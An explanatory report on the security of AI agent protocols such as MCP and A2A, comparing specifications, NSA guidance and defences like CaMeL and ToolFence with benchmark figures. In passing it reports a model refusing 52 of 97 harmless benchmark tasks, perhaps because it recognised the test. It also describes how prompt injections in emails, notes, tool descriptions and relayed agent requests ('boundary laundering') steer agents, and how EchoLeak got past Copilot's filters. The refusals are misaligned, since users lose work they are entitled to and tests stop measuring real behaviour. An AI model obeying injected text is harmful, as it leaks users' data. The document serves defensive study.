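The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is tolerant in some places and strict in others. Its authorization rules say implementations SHOULD accept capital letters in parts of a server's address "for robustness and interoperability". The same page forbids clients to make any such allowance when they compare an authorization server's name with the one they recorded. The difference is sensible, because an attacker could exploit a loose comparison. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is also strict about a feature that copies tool inputs into web headers.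 A client on the web must drop any tool whose definition breaks the feature's rules and should log the reason, while the server's other tools keep working.

### Which protections are optional for agents

Most of MCP's rules about what the user sees and approves are recommendations. The table combines MCP's July 2026 rules with A2A's. The A2A entries come from *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* (2025), by the security company Semgrep, and *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), an analysis of several agent protocols.

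| Protection | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Any authorization at all | MCP | Optional |
| A person who can refuse tool calls | MCP | SHOULD |
| Showing the user a tool's inputs before the call | MCP | SHOULD |
| Telling apart tools with the same name | MCP | SHOULD |
| The authorization server's name in its response | MCP | SHOULD |
| Distrust of a tool's stated behaviour, unless the server is trusted | MCP | MUST |
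| Removal of harmful content from tool outputs | MCP | MUST |
| Signatures on agent cards | A2A | Optional |
| Short-lived tokens | A2A | No rule |
| The user's consent before agents share private data | A2A | No rule |

Optional signatures on agent cards have the weakness that downgrade attacks exploit. If a client accepts unsigned cards, an impostor can leave out the signature instead of forging one. A client that refused unsigned cards would be safer but would lose contact with every honest agent whose publisher hadn't signed its card, like the small company that rejected unauthenticated mail in 2010. Semgrep expected card spoofing to become part of the internet's constant background of low-effort attacks. It also noted in December 2025 that few companies were running A2A in production. That is an argument for requiring signatures early, while few publishers would have to change.

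A developer can let an agent call tools without asking the user and still claim to follow MCP. The November 2025 edition of Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) says that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But it also says that words such as MUST are binding only in capitals, and this "must" is in lower case. The July rules on tools make confirmation a SHOULD.

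The November edition states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and recommends that developers build consent screens and access controls. This is correct for consent, because a server receives the same message whether a person read the request carefully, clicked without looking or never saw it. Similarly, TLS can't make a company guard its private key.

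The statement is less convincing for things the other party can check. The standard could require clients to reject unsigned data, altered tool descriptions and overlong text fields, since clients can detect all three. TLS 1.3 is enforced this way, with each side rejecting what the standard no longer allows. Semgrep takes a similar position on A2A, arguing that a protocol can only require some form of authorization and isn't responsible for deciding who may do what.

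### The NSA's assessment and AgentRFC

In May 2026, the NSA compared MCP with early web protocols and said MCP had been released with a "flexible and underspecified design". This gave developers freedom but left them to guess what safe use required. The agency concluded that MCP's security depends mainly on how disciplined its implementers are, and that MCP had spread faster than its security model had developed. It also argued that developers can't fix the problems one interface at a time, because a small mismatch between two components' assumptions can grow as work passes through other components.

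The July revision removed the sessions that the NSA had criticised. It also clarified that a server may limit the tools it shows each caller to those the caller has permission to use, which partly answers a complaint about access roles. Other criticisms still apply. For example, the Model Context Protocol project is retiring the protocol's own logging feature in favour of outside tools, so how complete the records are will still depend on each developer.

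Zheng and Zhang examined the question more formally in March 2026. They covered MCP, A2A, a negotiation protocol called ANP and two protocols abbreviated as ACP, one of which connects code editors to coding agents. They extracted the binding and recommended rules from each specification (37 of them for MCP) and turned them into models. They then searched the models by computer for permitted sequences of steps that violated any of 11 security principles, such as not letting an agent pass on more authority than it received. They found 33 violations across the five protocols. In a separate comparison of layers, only the encryption of connections was complete in all the protocols they assessed, and the protocols inherit that encryption from TLS.

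Some of the 33 violations concern requirements that software fails to meet, some concern recommendations, and others concern principles that are absent from the specification. MCP's specification only recommends user consent and logging, and it doesn't include a cryptographic link between a tool's description and its publisher. A2A's doesn't include limits on delegated authority. A protocol can therefore "violate" a principle that its specification doesn't require, and the total measures distance from the researchers' own idea of a complete standard.

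The total is also hard to convert into a failure rate. The rate would be 60% if all five protocols were checked against all 11 principles, giving 55 combinations, but the paper elsewhere mentions only seven checked principles for one protocol. The researchers describe their results as preliminary. Their models contained two or three agents and depended on people's interpretation of the specifications, and the versions they used predate MCP's July revision.

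They also built five models in which two protocols, or two servers, shared a bridge, and tested 21 properties that should survive the combination. Twenty failed. In the model that joined MCP to A2A, text injected through a tool led an agent to delegate more authority than it should have. In another, an operation that needed the user's consent under one protocol skipped that check by going through another with no such rule. This resembles a downgrade attack, because a system that accepts two routes is only as strict as the weaker one. The models show that the protocols' rules permit these outcomes, but not how often working systems produce them.

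### Twelve months' notice

MCP's maintainers have tried to keep outdated parof the protocol from staying in use as long as SSL 3.0 did. *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) sets out a procedure for retiring old features and cites the end of TLS 1.0 and 1.1 as a precedent. Large companies that use MCP had told the maintainers that supporting past versions indefinitely was "corrosive tech debt".

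Each feature is now active, deprecated or removed. A deprecated feature still works, but new software shouldn't adopt it, and the official development kits must mark it as outdated. It must stay in the specification for at least twelve months after the release that first marks it as deprecated. The maintainers can shorten this to ninety days if a flaw has no other fix and either attackers are exploiting it or someone has published a security advisory about it.

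In practice, the wait is slightly longer than a year because the Model Context Protocol project moved in November 2026 to two releases a year, on the last Tuesdays of March and September. The project deprecated dynamic registration, the older way for clients to describe themselves, on 28 July 2026. Its twelve-month deprecation period ends in July 2027, so the first regular release that could drop it is due on 28 September 2027, fourteen months after the deprecation. The rule on naming the authorization server could become mandatory sooner, since the next release is due on 30 March 2027.

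Removal isn't automatic, and a feature can remain deprecated for much longer. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol project's register of deprecated features listed none as removed under the policy. More importantly, the policy changes only the specification. A software development kit may keep supporting an old feature for as long as it supports a version of the specification that included it, and an unmaintained server will keep using the feature.

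An application that wants to reach servers that support only older versions of MCP has to accept those versions, which brings back some of the downgrade problem. TLS protects most MCP traffic on the web, so an attacker on the network can't easily force a downgrade the way the POODLE attack did. But a malicious server can claim to support nothing newer. The makers of large AI applications could announce a date after which they will refuse old versions, as browser makers did. Until they do, operators of small servers have little reason to upgrade quickly.

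### Where the comparison fails

MCP's maintainers have come close to replacing their protocol in a single release, which email's designers could never have done with SMTP. They added request batching in March 2025 and removed it in June without a notice period. In July 2026, 20 months after MCP first appeared, they dropped the handshake and sessions. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* said companies had twelve months to prepare.

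This is possible because a few organisations maintain the main kits and the largest applications, and because many servers are small programs that a developer can update in an afternoon. MCP's exposure therefore isn't fixed the way email's was by 1995. This flexibility may not last, because the Model Context Protocol project says that it doesn't intend breaking changes to be the norm, and that software built for the July edition should work with later ones without a rewrite of its basic machinery. Companies have good reasons to want that stability, but each year of it will also make a missing protection harder to add.

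TLS and MCP also differ in how much of a message the receiver can check. A TLS message has an exact grammar, so a program can reject anything outside it. MCP's grammar covers only the outer layers of a message. A weather server can declare that it returns a temperature as a number, and a client can refuse anything else. If the server also returns a written summary, the grammar requires only that it be text, so a summary containing an injected instruction is still valid.

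MCP requires servers to "sanitize" their outputs, but this rule is hard to follow and to test. Zheng and Zhang found that the official kit did nothing to meet it and classed this as a breach of a binding rule, which is formally correct. But the rule doesn't define which text is harmful, and a server that returns someone's email can't remove every sentence that sounds like an instruction without damaging the email. A developer can comply with a ban on SSL 3.0 by deleting it and can test the result in seconds, but nobody can test compliance with the MCP rule in the same way.

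Language models also take Postel's advice further than any earlier receiver. They can make sense of misspelled requests, missing fields and half-finished sentences, and people use them partly for that reason. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) relies on this tolerance when a tool call fails. Under its rules, the client should pass the server's error message to the model so that the model can correct its inputs and try again. If the message says that a departure date must be in the future, the agent can fix the date without asking the user. But error messages also give the server's owner another place to put text that the model will read and may act on.

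## Limiting what a message can make an agent do

An agent that reads email, web pages or error messages will sometimes read text that a stranger wrote to mislead it. Some defences let the agent read such text but try to limit what it can make the agent do, so that the agent can still deal with strangers. In benchmark tests, the strongest have stopped nearly all attacks that arrive in tool results. They do less well against poisoned tool descriptions and attacks spread over many steps, and most of them reduce the number of tasks the agent completes.

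### Input that a program can check

Language-theoretic security treats the messages a program should accept as a language with its own grammar. As Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argued in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), a program can handle input safely only if it can first decide whether the input is valid. Otherwise it will act on messages its designers never considered, and attackers look for such messages.

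For some input languages, no program can always decide whether an input is valid. The best-known problem of this kind is the halting problem, which asks whether a program will ever stop running. If a message format is powerful enough to express any computation, checking a message can be just as hard, and more testing won't help. Sassaman and colleagues therefore recommend that each protocol use the simplest language that does its job. Fixed-length formats are the easiest to check. JSON, the format of MCP's messages, allows lists within lists but is still simple enough to check completely.

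They also want every program that reads a message to interpret it the same way. Their example is a website certificate that contains several names. One library read only the first name, while some browsers also accepted the others, so a certificate could pass a check for one site and then work for another.

Ordinary language fails the validity test for a slightly different reason. Nobody could write a list of the valid messages for a program to check against, even if a limit on length made the list finite, because validity depends on what the user wants. "Please forward this to the treasurer" is a proper instruction if the user asked the agent to deal with the day's post, but an injection if the user asked only for a summary. Using one model to screen text for another also breaks the second rule, since nobody can show that the two models interpret the text the same way.

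Typed fields can pass the test. If a delivery status must be one of five words, for example, the field can't carry an injected instruction. The value can still be false, and a correctly formatted email address can still belong to the wrong person. Typed fields also discard anything that doesn't fit them, which matters little for a weather tool but makes an email reader nearly useless.

A developer can often keep a tool but restrict the language it accepts. For databases, Sassaman and colleagues recommend defining a small safe subset of the query language for each application and rejecting all other queries. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, similarly prefers a tool that runs one prepared query to one that runs any query the model writes. Such restrictions reduce flexibility, because someone has to foresee each query that users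 will need.

### A plan made before reading anything

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets an agent work with free text but stops that text from adding actions to the agent's plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the design builds on Simon Willison's proposal to divide an agent's work between two language models.

The first model, the planner, reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program. It never reads the documents or messages that the tools return. Ordinary software called an interpreter then runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs a fact from a piece of text, the interpreter gives the text to the second model, which has no tools, and stores the answer as a value. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people allowed to read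 it. These labels carry over to anything computed from the value, and are checked against a set of rules before each tool call.

Suppose a member of a book club asks an agent to find next month's book in the club's shared notes and send the title to Tomasz. The planner might write:

```
notes = read_document("book club notes")
title = extract(notes, "title of next month's book")
send_message("Tomasz", title)
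```

Someone has added an instruction to the notes for assistants to send the title to the whole village. The planner never reads this line, and its program contains only one message to one person, so the title isn't sent to the village. The second model reads the line but can't send messages. Before the interpreter sends the title, it checks whether Tomasz may read the club's notes. If he isn't a member, a rule can block the message or leave the decision to the user.

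The line could still make the second model return the wrong title, and Tomasz would read the wrong book. The notes can also affect which part of a plan runs. If the user asks the agent to send one message when the meeting is on and another when it is cancelled, anyone who can edit the notes can choose which one it sends.

The rules matter most when the recipient also comes from the notes, for example when the user asks the agent to message whoever is hosting. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that splitting the models does not by itself protect the data that goes into an action. CaMeL's rules can protect that data by blocking the agent from sending a confidential document to an unauthorised address, even if the address came from manipulated text. However, someone has to write those rules and decide who may read which data.

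### What planning ahead costs

CaMeL's original results were encouraging. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines office tasks with injection attacks, while an undefended system solved 84%.

A later comparison found much larger drawbacks. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, tested CaMeL with Alibaba's Qwen3-max and found that no AgentDojo attack succeeded. But the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 66.3% to 43.1%, and on a sample of 200 cases CaMeL took 12.95 times as long as the undefended agent. The three researchers designed a competing defence, but they report using the same model versions and attacks throughout.

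The choice of model probably explains part of the difference, because it is hard to plan without seeing the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates to four others. CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

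Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens one file and finds it needs another can open that too, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for it. In some trials, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The program continued with the wrong data because it did not check for a substitution.

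CaMeL also makes it harder to connect new tools. The planner has to write code for a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs an exact description of the output's format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to both of their benchmarks. They call this a modest, one-time job, which is fair for a fixed set of tools but less so for an open market that gains hundreds of servers a day. MCP already lets servers declare the format of their results, so stricter rules for these declarations would help both CaMeL and ordinary checking.

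### Instructions between agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another, even if both agents use CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a main agent got information about job applicants from a database agent and asked a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained an injected instruction, which the first two agents correctly handled as data. The main agent then pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added an email to an outsider.

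They call this *boundary laundering*, because text loses its untrusted label when it passes between agents. They also show that it is hard to avoid in any hierarchy of agents. Suppose one agent has a tool that returns untrusted text. If that agent has a subordinate, a user can ask the agent to instruct the subordinate based on the text. If the agent has only a superior, the superior can receive the text and include it in the next instruction it sends back. In both cases, untrusted text influences an agent's plan. The proof assumes only that agents can use a tool's result in a later call, which nearly all useful agents can do.

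The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction that the receiving planner reads and a set of named values that it can use but not see. In the book club example, the instruction would be to send the supplied title to the supplied recipient, and the title itself would be passed separately as a named value. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool.

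Across five models, with 949 attack cases for each, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL used boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL reduced completion of the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the rules on data, so the tests covered only the agents' choice of actions. Multi-CaMeL also inherits a known flaw in the interpreter. If untrusted text decides which of two values the program uses, the chosen value may keep a trusted label.

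The method would be harder to use between agents run by different parties. The sender has to separate instructions from data honestly, and the receiver can't check that it did. Agents from different makers would also need an agreed way to mark the two parts, which a standard such as A2A could provide. A company that runs the whole system can enforce both the separation and the marking itself.

### Checking where each input came from

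ToolFence lets the agent plan as it goes and checks each action instead. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, but another message tells the agent to use a different account. The agent would call the same payment tool with the same amount, so checking the tool's name would not reveal the problem. The two payments differ in where the account number came from.

Before the agent starts, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. Each permission names a tool, the allowed sources for its inputs, the stage of the task and the number of uses. Ordinary software then checks every call against this list. If the agent needs something the list doesn't cover, another isolated model decides whether the user's request justifies it. This allows for unforeseen steps, such as searching a drive for a file before attaching it.

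Li, Cao and Xiao compared ToolFence with 12 other defences. The table gives some of the results for Qwen3-max. *Spotlighting* marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it, and *PromptArmor* uses a language model to remove suspicious content. *Tool Filter* restricts which tools the agent can use, and *AttriGuard* tests whether the agent would still make a tool call if outside text had less influence.

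| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks in tool results | Poisoned tool descriptions | Attacks over many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 38.1% | 76.3% |
| Spotlighting | 70.1% | 11.2% | 36.2% | 74.4% |
| PromptArmor | 63.2% | 0.8% | 22.4% | 60.3% |
| Tool Filter | 48.3% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 40.4% |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0.0% | 12.3% | 35.2% |
| AttriGuard | 61.2% | 0.0% | 16.4% | 38.1% |
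| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0.0% | 6.1% | 29.4% |

The last three columns show how often attacks succeeded, and the first two columns of figures come from AgentDojo. The other two columns are much less reassuring than the AgentDojo results, which on their own suggest that AttriGuard and ToolFence almost solve the problem with few drawbacks. Poisoned descriptions probably get past CaMeL because its planner has to read the descriptions to write a program and treats them as trusted. This is a serious gap for MCP, where strangers write many of the descriptions.

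Tests with parts of ToolFence removed show what each part contributes. On another benchmark, with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against the full system and 24.0% of the time without the checks on inputs. Without the second model's approval of unforeseen steps, attacks were no more successful, but the agent completed only 35.8% of its tasks under attack, compared with 44.3% for the full system. On the AgentDojo sample, the full system took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, far less than CaMeL took.

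In a separate test of 285 unauthorised actions, ToolFence's checks let five through. All five came from one task in which the user's request contained the attacker's account number, described as a new landlord's. Because the number did come from the user, checking its source could not expose the attack. Attacks over many steps pose a similar problem, because false records can make a harmful action look like a normal part of the job.

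Some tasks also require an agent to follow instructions in outside text. Li, Cao and Xiao give the example of a website that emails a login code and tells the user where to enter it. A defence that ignored all such instructions would make this task impossible. ToolFence can allow it because the user asked the agent to log in, but a model still has to judge whether a new step serves the request.

### Attackers who keep trying

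An attack success rate of zero on a benchmark means only that the benchmark's attacks failed. The AgentDojo figures in the table come from six standard ways of wording an injection. A model wrote the attacks through repeated refinement, but the wording was not then adapted to each defence, whereas a real attacker can see what fails and change it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked across several model families and in 21 of the 41 test scenarios, so switching to another company's model may not help much.

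The rates depend heavily on the test. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 24.6% of the injections in their test, nearly three times its rate in the contest. GPT-5.5 followed none, even without CaMeL, but they warn against reading this as general resistance. A model that refuses too readily can also look secure while being of little use. They found that Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark.

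The number of attempts matters too. In Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 86% of the time (1 − 0.822¹⁰). The measured success rate was lower even after 200 attempts, so the model probably resisted consistently in some cases and was consistently weak in others. In the weak cases, a low success rate on the first attempt offers little protection because an attacker can easily send more emails.

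Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions but only 97.13% of injections in outside content. If the second figure is per attempt, about one injection in 35 succeeds. An agent that reads thousands of strangers' messages would need protection beyond the model's own resistance.

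Gray Swan now runs its contests regularly, with support from the British and American government AI institutes and several model developers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on finished agent products. Testing products should give a better picture than testing models alone, since products include other safeguards.

CaMeL should hold up better than a trained model against an attacker who keeps trying, because its planner never reads the attacker's text. This holds only if the interpreter has no bugs and the tool descriptions are accurate. None of the published CaMeL results covered here come from tests against attackers who could study the interpreter and adapt to it.

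### Pinning, gateways and sandboxes

Other defences work outside the model, and most are ordinary security measures applied to MCP. A company can add them to an existing system, but their effects on agents are less well measured. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends many of them without giving any costs.

*Pinning* means accepting only the exact version that the user or company has reviewed. The client computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of a tool's description when the tool is approved and compares it with a new hash whenever the server sends the description again. If the hashes differ, the client stops using the tool until somebody reviews the change. This detects the silent changes that rug pulls depend on. It doesn't protect against a description that was harmful from the start, or against instructions in a tool's results.

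The main drawback of pinning is that it requires more reviews. If a user has fifty servers and each changes a description once a month, the user will have to review about 600 changes a year, or nearly 12 a week. The NSA notes that changes to an approved server may be small background improvements, so most of those reviews would concern legitimate updates. A company could review each change once for all its employees, which would reduce the work but delay new features.

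A company can pin the server's code as well. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends using signed packages and exact versions instead of accepting updates automatically. This works for a server on the user's machine, but a remote server's operator can change its code without changing its description. For remote servers, the group suggests hardware that can prove which code is running. This would reveal that a program had been substituted, but it wouldn't reveal a bug in the approved one.

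A *gateway* is a program through which all of an organisation's agent traffic passes. It can restrict agents to approved servers, keep records and block messages to unknown destinations. The NSA recommends filtering outgoing connections by specific address and method. This would prevent an agent from sending files to an unapproved site, but it would not have prevented the GitHub leak, because the private data appeared on GitHub itself, which the agent needed for its work.

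An administrator must then approve every new destination, which removes some of the freedom that MCP offers. Gateways that interpret the content of MCP messages could make finer distinctions, but in May 2026 the NSA called them limited and still maturing, and advised caution in using them with sensitive data. A gateway that inspects everything also becomes a valuable target for attackers.

A *sandbox* restricts what a program can do on the machine where it runs. A calculator tool, for example, doesn't need access to the user's photographs or the network, so a sandbox can block both. If attackers find a bug in the tool, or if its maker is dishonest, the sandbox limits the damage to what the tool was allowed to reach. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that containers, a common way of packaging servers, are not a strong enough barrier alone.

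Sandboxes work well against harmful code but do little against harmful text, such as the poisoned description in the WhatsApp demonstration. They also take some work to set up, because a tool that edits files needs access to the right folders and will break if the settings are too strict.

### Asking the user

Human approval can in principle stop any harmful action, including one that no rule covers, but people approve most of an agent's requests. Suppose an agent asks for permission fifty times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful. The user will see a harmful request about once every 200 days, after approving nearly 10,000 harmless ones, and few people would still be reading carefully by then.

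The Coalition for Secure AI recommends against relying on users as the only safeguard, because they may not understand what a request means for security. When approval is necessary, the request should state plainly what will happen. The group also suggests that companies lock their settings so that ordinary employees can't turn off confirmations. Even with locked settings, employees could still approve requests without reading them.

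Approval is probably most useful for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to new recipients. An agent could then read and search without interruption, and the user would see perhaps two or three requests a day. Attacks that use only actions that don't need approval would still be possible. Approval also adds a delay of minutes or hours whenever the user is away, which rules it out for agents that work overnight.

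### Keeping three abilities apart

Willison's explanation of the GitHub leak suggests that no agent should have private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out all at once. Without a way to send information out, an agent may still be misled, but it can't leak anything. Without private data, it has no secrets to reveal, and without untrusted content, it receives no instructions from outsiders.

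The rule does not depend on judging whether a text is harmful, so rewording an attack does not defeat it. But it only prevents leaks. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete files may still delete the wrong ones without sending anything to anyone.

MCP makes the rule hard to keep because a user who adds one server can leave an agent with all three abilities. To prevent this, the client would have to know which of them each tool provides, and it can't rely on an untrusted server's description. A tool that fetches web pages provides two, since it brings in outside text and sends requests to outside servers.

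The NSA's advice on separating data is similar to this rule. The agency suggests grouping tools into zones, so that publicly available tools handle public data such as weather reports, while tools for health or financial records are kept separate under tighter control. It also prefers a local MCP server for private data. A company can enforce these zones without waiting for a new standard.

This restriction severely limits a personal assistant, because many ordinary tasks need all three abilities. To answer a stranger's email about a free afternoon, an agent has to read the email, look at a private calendar and send a reply. Dividing the work between two agents helps only if they exchange very little. If the agent that reads the email passes its text to the agent with the calendar, the result is boundary laundering again. The first agent could instead pass only a date and a number of hours,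 which a program can check, but then the second agent wouldn't receive anything else the email said.

### The NSA's advice and InterSAGE

The NSA's May 2026 guidance makes nine recommendations. Besides sandboxing and separating data, it advises organisations to choose maintained projects, check the inputs to every tool, sign messages, filter outputs, keep detailed logs, track and repair known flaws, and scan their own networks for forgotten MCP servers.

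The NSA's advice on inputs goes beyond checking their format. It describes a calculator whose numbers look valid while another input, the context, makes it read or write files. The NSA recommends that systems block inputs whose source is unclear, which resembles ToolFence's checks. Signed messages with expiry times would make requests harder to alter or replay, but they would not affect injection, because an agent that has followed a stranger's instruction will sign the resulting request as usual.

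These recommendations draw on known incidents and established practice, but the NSA does not report any tests of how well they work together. Some, such as repairing known flaws, are clearly worth the effort. Others are weaker than they sound. For example, filtering outputs for forbidden words will miss an instruction in polite, ordinary language. Without logs, a company may never learn which message caused an attack, though logs don't prevent attacks.

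InterSAGE, the design by Zou and colleagues, is more ambitious and less tested. It would add a layer of identity and permissions beneath protocols such as MCP and A2A. Each agent would have a certificate that separately identifies its developer, its code, its operator and the setting it runs in. An attacker who broke into the operator's systems could not then pass off different code as the original. Whoever supplied an agent's skills would also have to sign them, whereas an A2A agent lists its own skills.

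Permissions could only shrink as work passed along. When two agents begin a session, its permissions would be those that both agents hold and the local policy also allows:

session = policy ∩ (agent A's limit ∩ agent B's limit)

Suppose agents A and B may both read calendars and book rooms, but only A may send email and only B may make payments. If an administrator's policy allows reading calendars and, by mistake, making payments, the session can still only read calendars because A doesn't have permission to make payments.

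If it worked as described, InterSAGE would remove much of the exposure to spoofed identities and growing permissions. But Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave formal proofs, speed measurements, implementation details and attack tests to later publications. Their comparison with rival designs therefore shows what each should do in theory. They also exclude prompt injection that makes an agent misuse permissions it properly holds, as happened in the GitHub attack.

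The scheme depends on a global registry that checks developers and operators and issues the certificates. An attacker who stole its main key could create convincing identities for anyone. If there were several registries instead, they would have to agree to recognise one another. Early users would gain little, since few other agents could check their certificates. A newcomer could still join an open market of this kind, but only after a registry had vouched for it.

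## Whether closed systems are safer

An organisation that doesn't want to defend itself against strangers' tools and agents can refuse to connect to them. Suppose a housing association wants an assistant that reads tenants' emails and books repairs. The association has three main alternatives to an open protocol.

An organization can have its own developers write *private connectors* to its mailbox and repairs calendar, including the tool descriptions. It can buy *one vendor's integrated assistant*, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, from the company that already runs its email. Or it can keep an *approved list* and accept outside tools only after someone has reviewed them.

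| Design | Strangers it excludes | Untrusted content that still gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Open protocol without a list | None | Tool descriptions, agent cards, and everything in the rows below |
| Approved list | Makers of unreviewed tools and agents | Later changes to approved tools, and whatever those tools fetch |
| One vendor's assistant | Outside makers of tools and agents | Emails, shared documents and web pages |
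| Private connectors | Outside makers of tools and agents | Content from every service the developers connect |

Under all four designs, a tenant's email reaches the model, because reading such emails is the assistant's job. A vendor can filter some outside content. For example, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, searches a stored index of the web by default instead of live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to injection, but still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

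A system can also be closed in one respect and open in another. Claude's directory uses an open protocol, MCP, but lists only vetted servers. OpenAI's 2023 plugin store used the company's own format but took submissions from outside developers. The housing association could therefore use MCP with two approved servers and keep most strangers out without writing any connectors.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

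Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this data by sending an employee an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could email them. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the attacker's email along with the company's documents and follow the email's instructions. Its answer sent confidential data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

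Microsoft had prepared for such attacks with a filter for injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of approved web domains. The researchers got past all three. They bypassed the list by using an approved Microsoft service that could relay data to an outside server.

In the attack that Ravia describes, Copilot retrieved the company's data through Microsoft's own interface. The attack involved no open agent protocol, and the attacker supplied neither a tool nor an agent.

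In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call this the first real-world exploit of its kind and say that people had largely considered earlier attacks theoretical. It was "real-world" in the sense that the product was in commercial use; Microsoft found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. Willison (2025) disputes the novelty, writing that similar leaks had already appeared in a dozen products.

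The repair shows an advantage of a closed system. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers did not have to do anything, whereas with MCP, thousands of server operators may each have to install an update. But Copilot's customers had no way to protect themselves sooner. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack, and the public learned of the flaw only in June.

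Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches added options to exclude outside communications from Copilot in some contexts. Using these options would block the attacker's route in, but it would also stop the housing association's assistant from reading tenants' emails.

### ChatGPT's plugin store in 2023

OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023, 20 months before MCP appeared. Each plugin had one description for the user, another for the model, and a description of its web interface in OpenAPI, a general standard for web services. OpenAI designed the plugin format and reviewed each plugin for its store. Microsoft announced in May 2023 that it would adopt the format, so it might have become a shared standard. The following findings all concern OpenAI's store.

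That month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack that began with a web page. According to Willison (2023), ChatGPT read the page through one plugin, fetched the user's latest email through another, made by the automation company Zapier, and sent the contents out through the first. *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, reports that Zapier quickly added a confirmation step that requires the user to be logged in. A confirmation link that needed no login would not have been enough, because the injected text could have included an instruction for ChatGPT to open it.

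Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* reports that 51 of 445 approved plugins in the store used OAuth, which suggested that they could act for the user. Rehberger tested a few and found more that a web page could misuse. One of them, Chat with Code, could make a user's private GitHub repositories public. Under its own rules, OpenAI would reject plugins that acted without confirmation, but this one passed review and was only later removed. The GitHub attack through MCP two years later had much the same cause.

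Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, examined 268 plugins more systematically in June and July 2023. They counted plugins that were capable of risky behaviour, whether or not anyone had misused them:

| What the plugin could help an attacker do | Plugins |
|---|---|
| Manipulate users | 37 |
| Collect users' data | 35 |
| Take over a user's account on another service | 27 |
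| Attract requests on a whole topic | 14 |
| Take requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Take over the ChatGPT session | 6 |

Many of these plugins probably had honest makers. One that manages a user's servers, for example, needs powerful access, but it counts as a risk because its maker could misuse that access. Another plugin's description for the model contained instructions that took over the session, which is a case of tool poisoning in a reviewed store before MCP existed. Two plugins had duplicates under the same name from different developers.

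OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to its platform. Iqbal and colleagues disagreed. At least one plugin maker told them it had reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, but OpenAI had not fixed it.

Another flaw was in ChatGPT's use of OAuth and involved no language. The security company Salt Labs found in June 2023 that it let a crafted link install an attacker's plugin on a victim's account (SecurityWeek describes the attack). TechTarget reports that Salt Labs saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws it found.

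OpenAI's plugin store had poisoned descriptions, confusing names and leaks between tools, and researchers later found the same problems in MCP. This is good evidence that a private format does not prevent them. It is weaker evidence against lists of approved plugins, because OpenAI's review was lax and a stricter review might have caught some of the faulty ones.

### Browsers and coding agents in 2026

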